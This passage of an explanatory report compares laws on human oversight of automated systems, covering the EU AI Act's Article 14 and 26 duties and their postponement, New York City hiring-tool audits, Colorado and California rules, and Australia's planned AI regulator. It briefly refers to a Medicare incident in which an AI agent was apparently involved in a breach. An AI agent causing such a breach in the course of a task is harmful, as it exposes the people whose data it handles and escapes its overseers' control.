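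None of these practices would have been enough in every case. A comparison group would not have made Robodebt lawful, and an appeal comes too late for someone in an aircraft when its automation fails. An organisation with little money should probably start with a fallback and the power to stop the system, because these limit the damage from faults nobody anticipated.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to making such practices compulsory. It imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in welfare, hiring, policing and courts, and some built into regulated products. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems,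 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

| Practice | What the Act requires for high-risk systems | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout with a comparison group | Testing before sale and monitoring afterwards | A comparison with the old way of working |
| Fallback capacity | The ability to disregard the system's output | Regular practice without the system |
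| Named owner | Oversight by competent people with authority | One person who answers for the results |
| Route of appeal | An explanation of certain decisions, and complaints to a regulator | An appeal on the merits, which depends on other law |
| Tested authority to stop | A stop button or similar procedure | Drills |

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a modest aim, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent the bias. The requirement's effect will depend largely on whether regulators accept a stop button and a training course as sufficient, or ask for evidence that overseers catch errors. The Act does not apply to military systems, so it would not have covered Patriot.

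Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as welfare and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. It is reasonable to give standards bodies time to finish the technical rules that companies are supposed to follow, but even the shorter delay, 16 months, is long compared with how quickly these cases developed. Robodebt had produced nearly 100,000 debts from averaged income less than five months after its full launch. Systems already on sale before the new dates are mostly exempt until their makers change the design significantly, which may happen soon for models that change every few months.

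American rules come mainly from states and cities, and those that require an audit are narrow. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. They could not tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because an employer can decide that the law doesn't cover its tool, for instance if staff have enough discretion. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races, so a tool that judges everyone equally badly can pass.

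Colorado's 2024 law went further, requiring annual impact assessments and, where technically feasible, an appeal to a human reviewer. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026 and debated narrowing it, so employers need to check which version applies. California's privacy regulator has written rules that apply from January 2027 to businesses that let software replace human judgement in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education or health care. A business must let people opt out unless it offers an appeal to someone with the authority to overturn the result. Under these rules, a review counts as human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, considers other relevant information and can change the decision. That definition is better than a bare requirement for a human in the process, but it still doesn't measure how many errors reviewers catch.

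The European and American rules were not written for agents like the one in the Medicare incident, and Australia is now trying to fill that gap. On 10 November its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the incident. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to allow independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents quickly. Officials will also consider making it an offence for a company to develop a harmful model without taking reasonable steps to prevent the harm. This would address the problem of intent, because prosecutors would have to prove that the company failed to take those steps rather than prove intent on the part of the software.

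These are still plans. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the review creates no reporting duty and sets no start date, and that the government expects to introduce legislation in 2027. A reporting deadline of a few days would have brought the Medicare incident to light in August, but a company reporting that fast will get some facts wrong, as OpenAI did about the credentials even after a month. The law should therefore require corrections and be lenient about honest early mistakes, or companies will have a reason to wait until their lawyers are certain.
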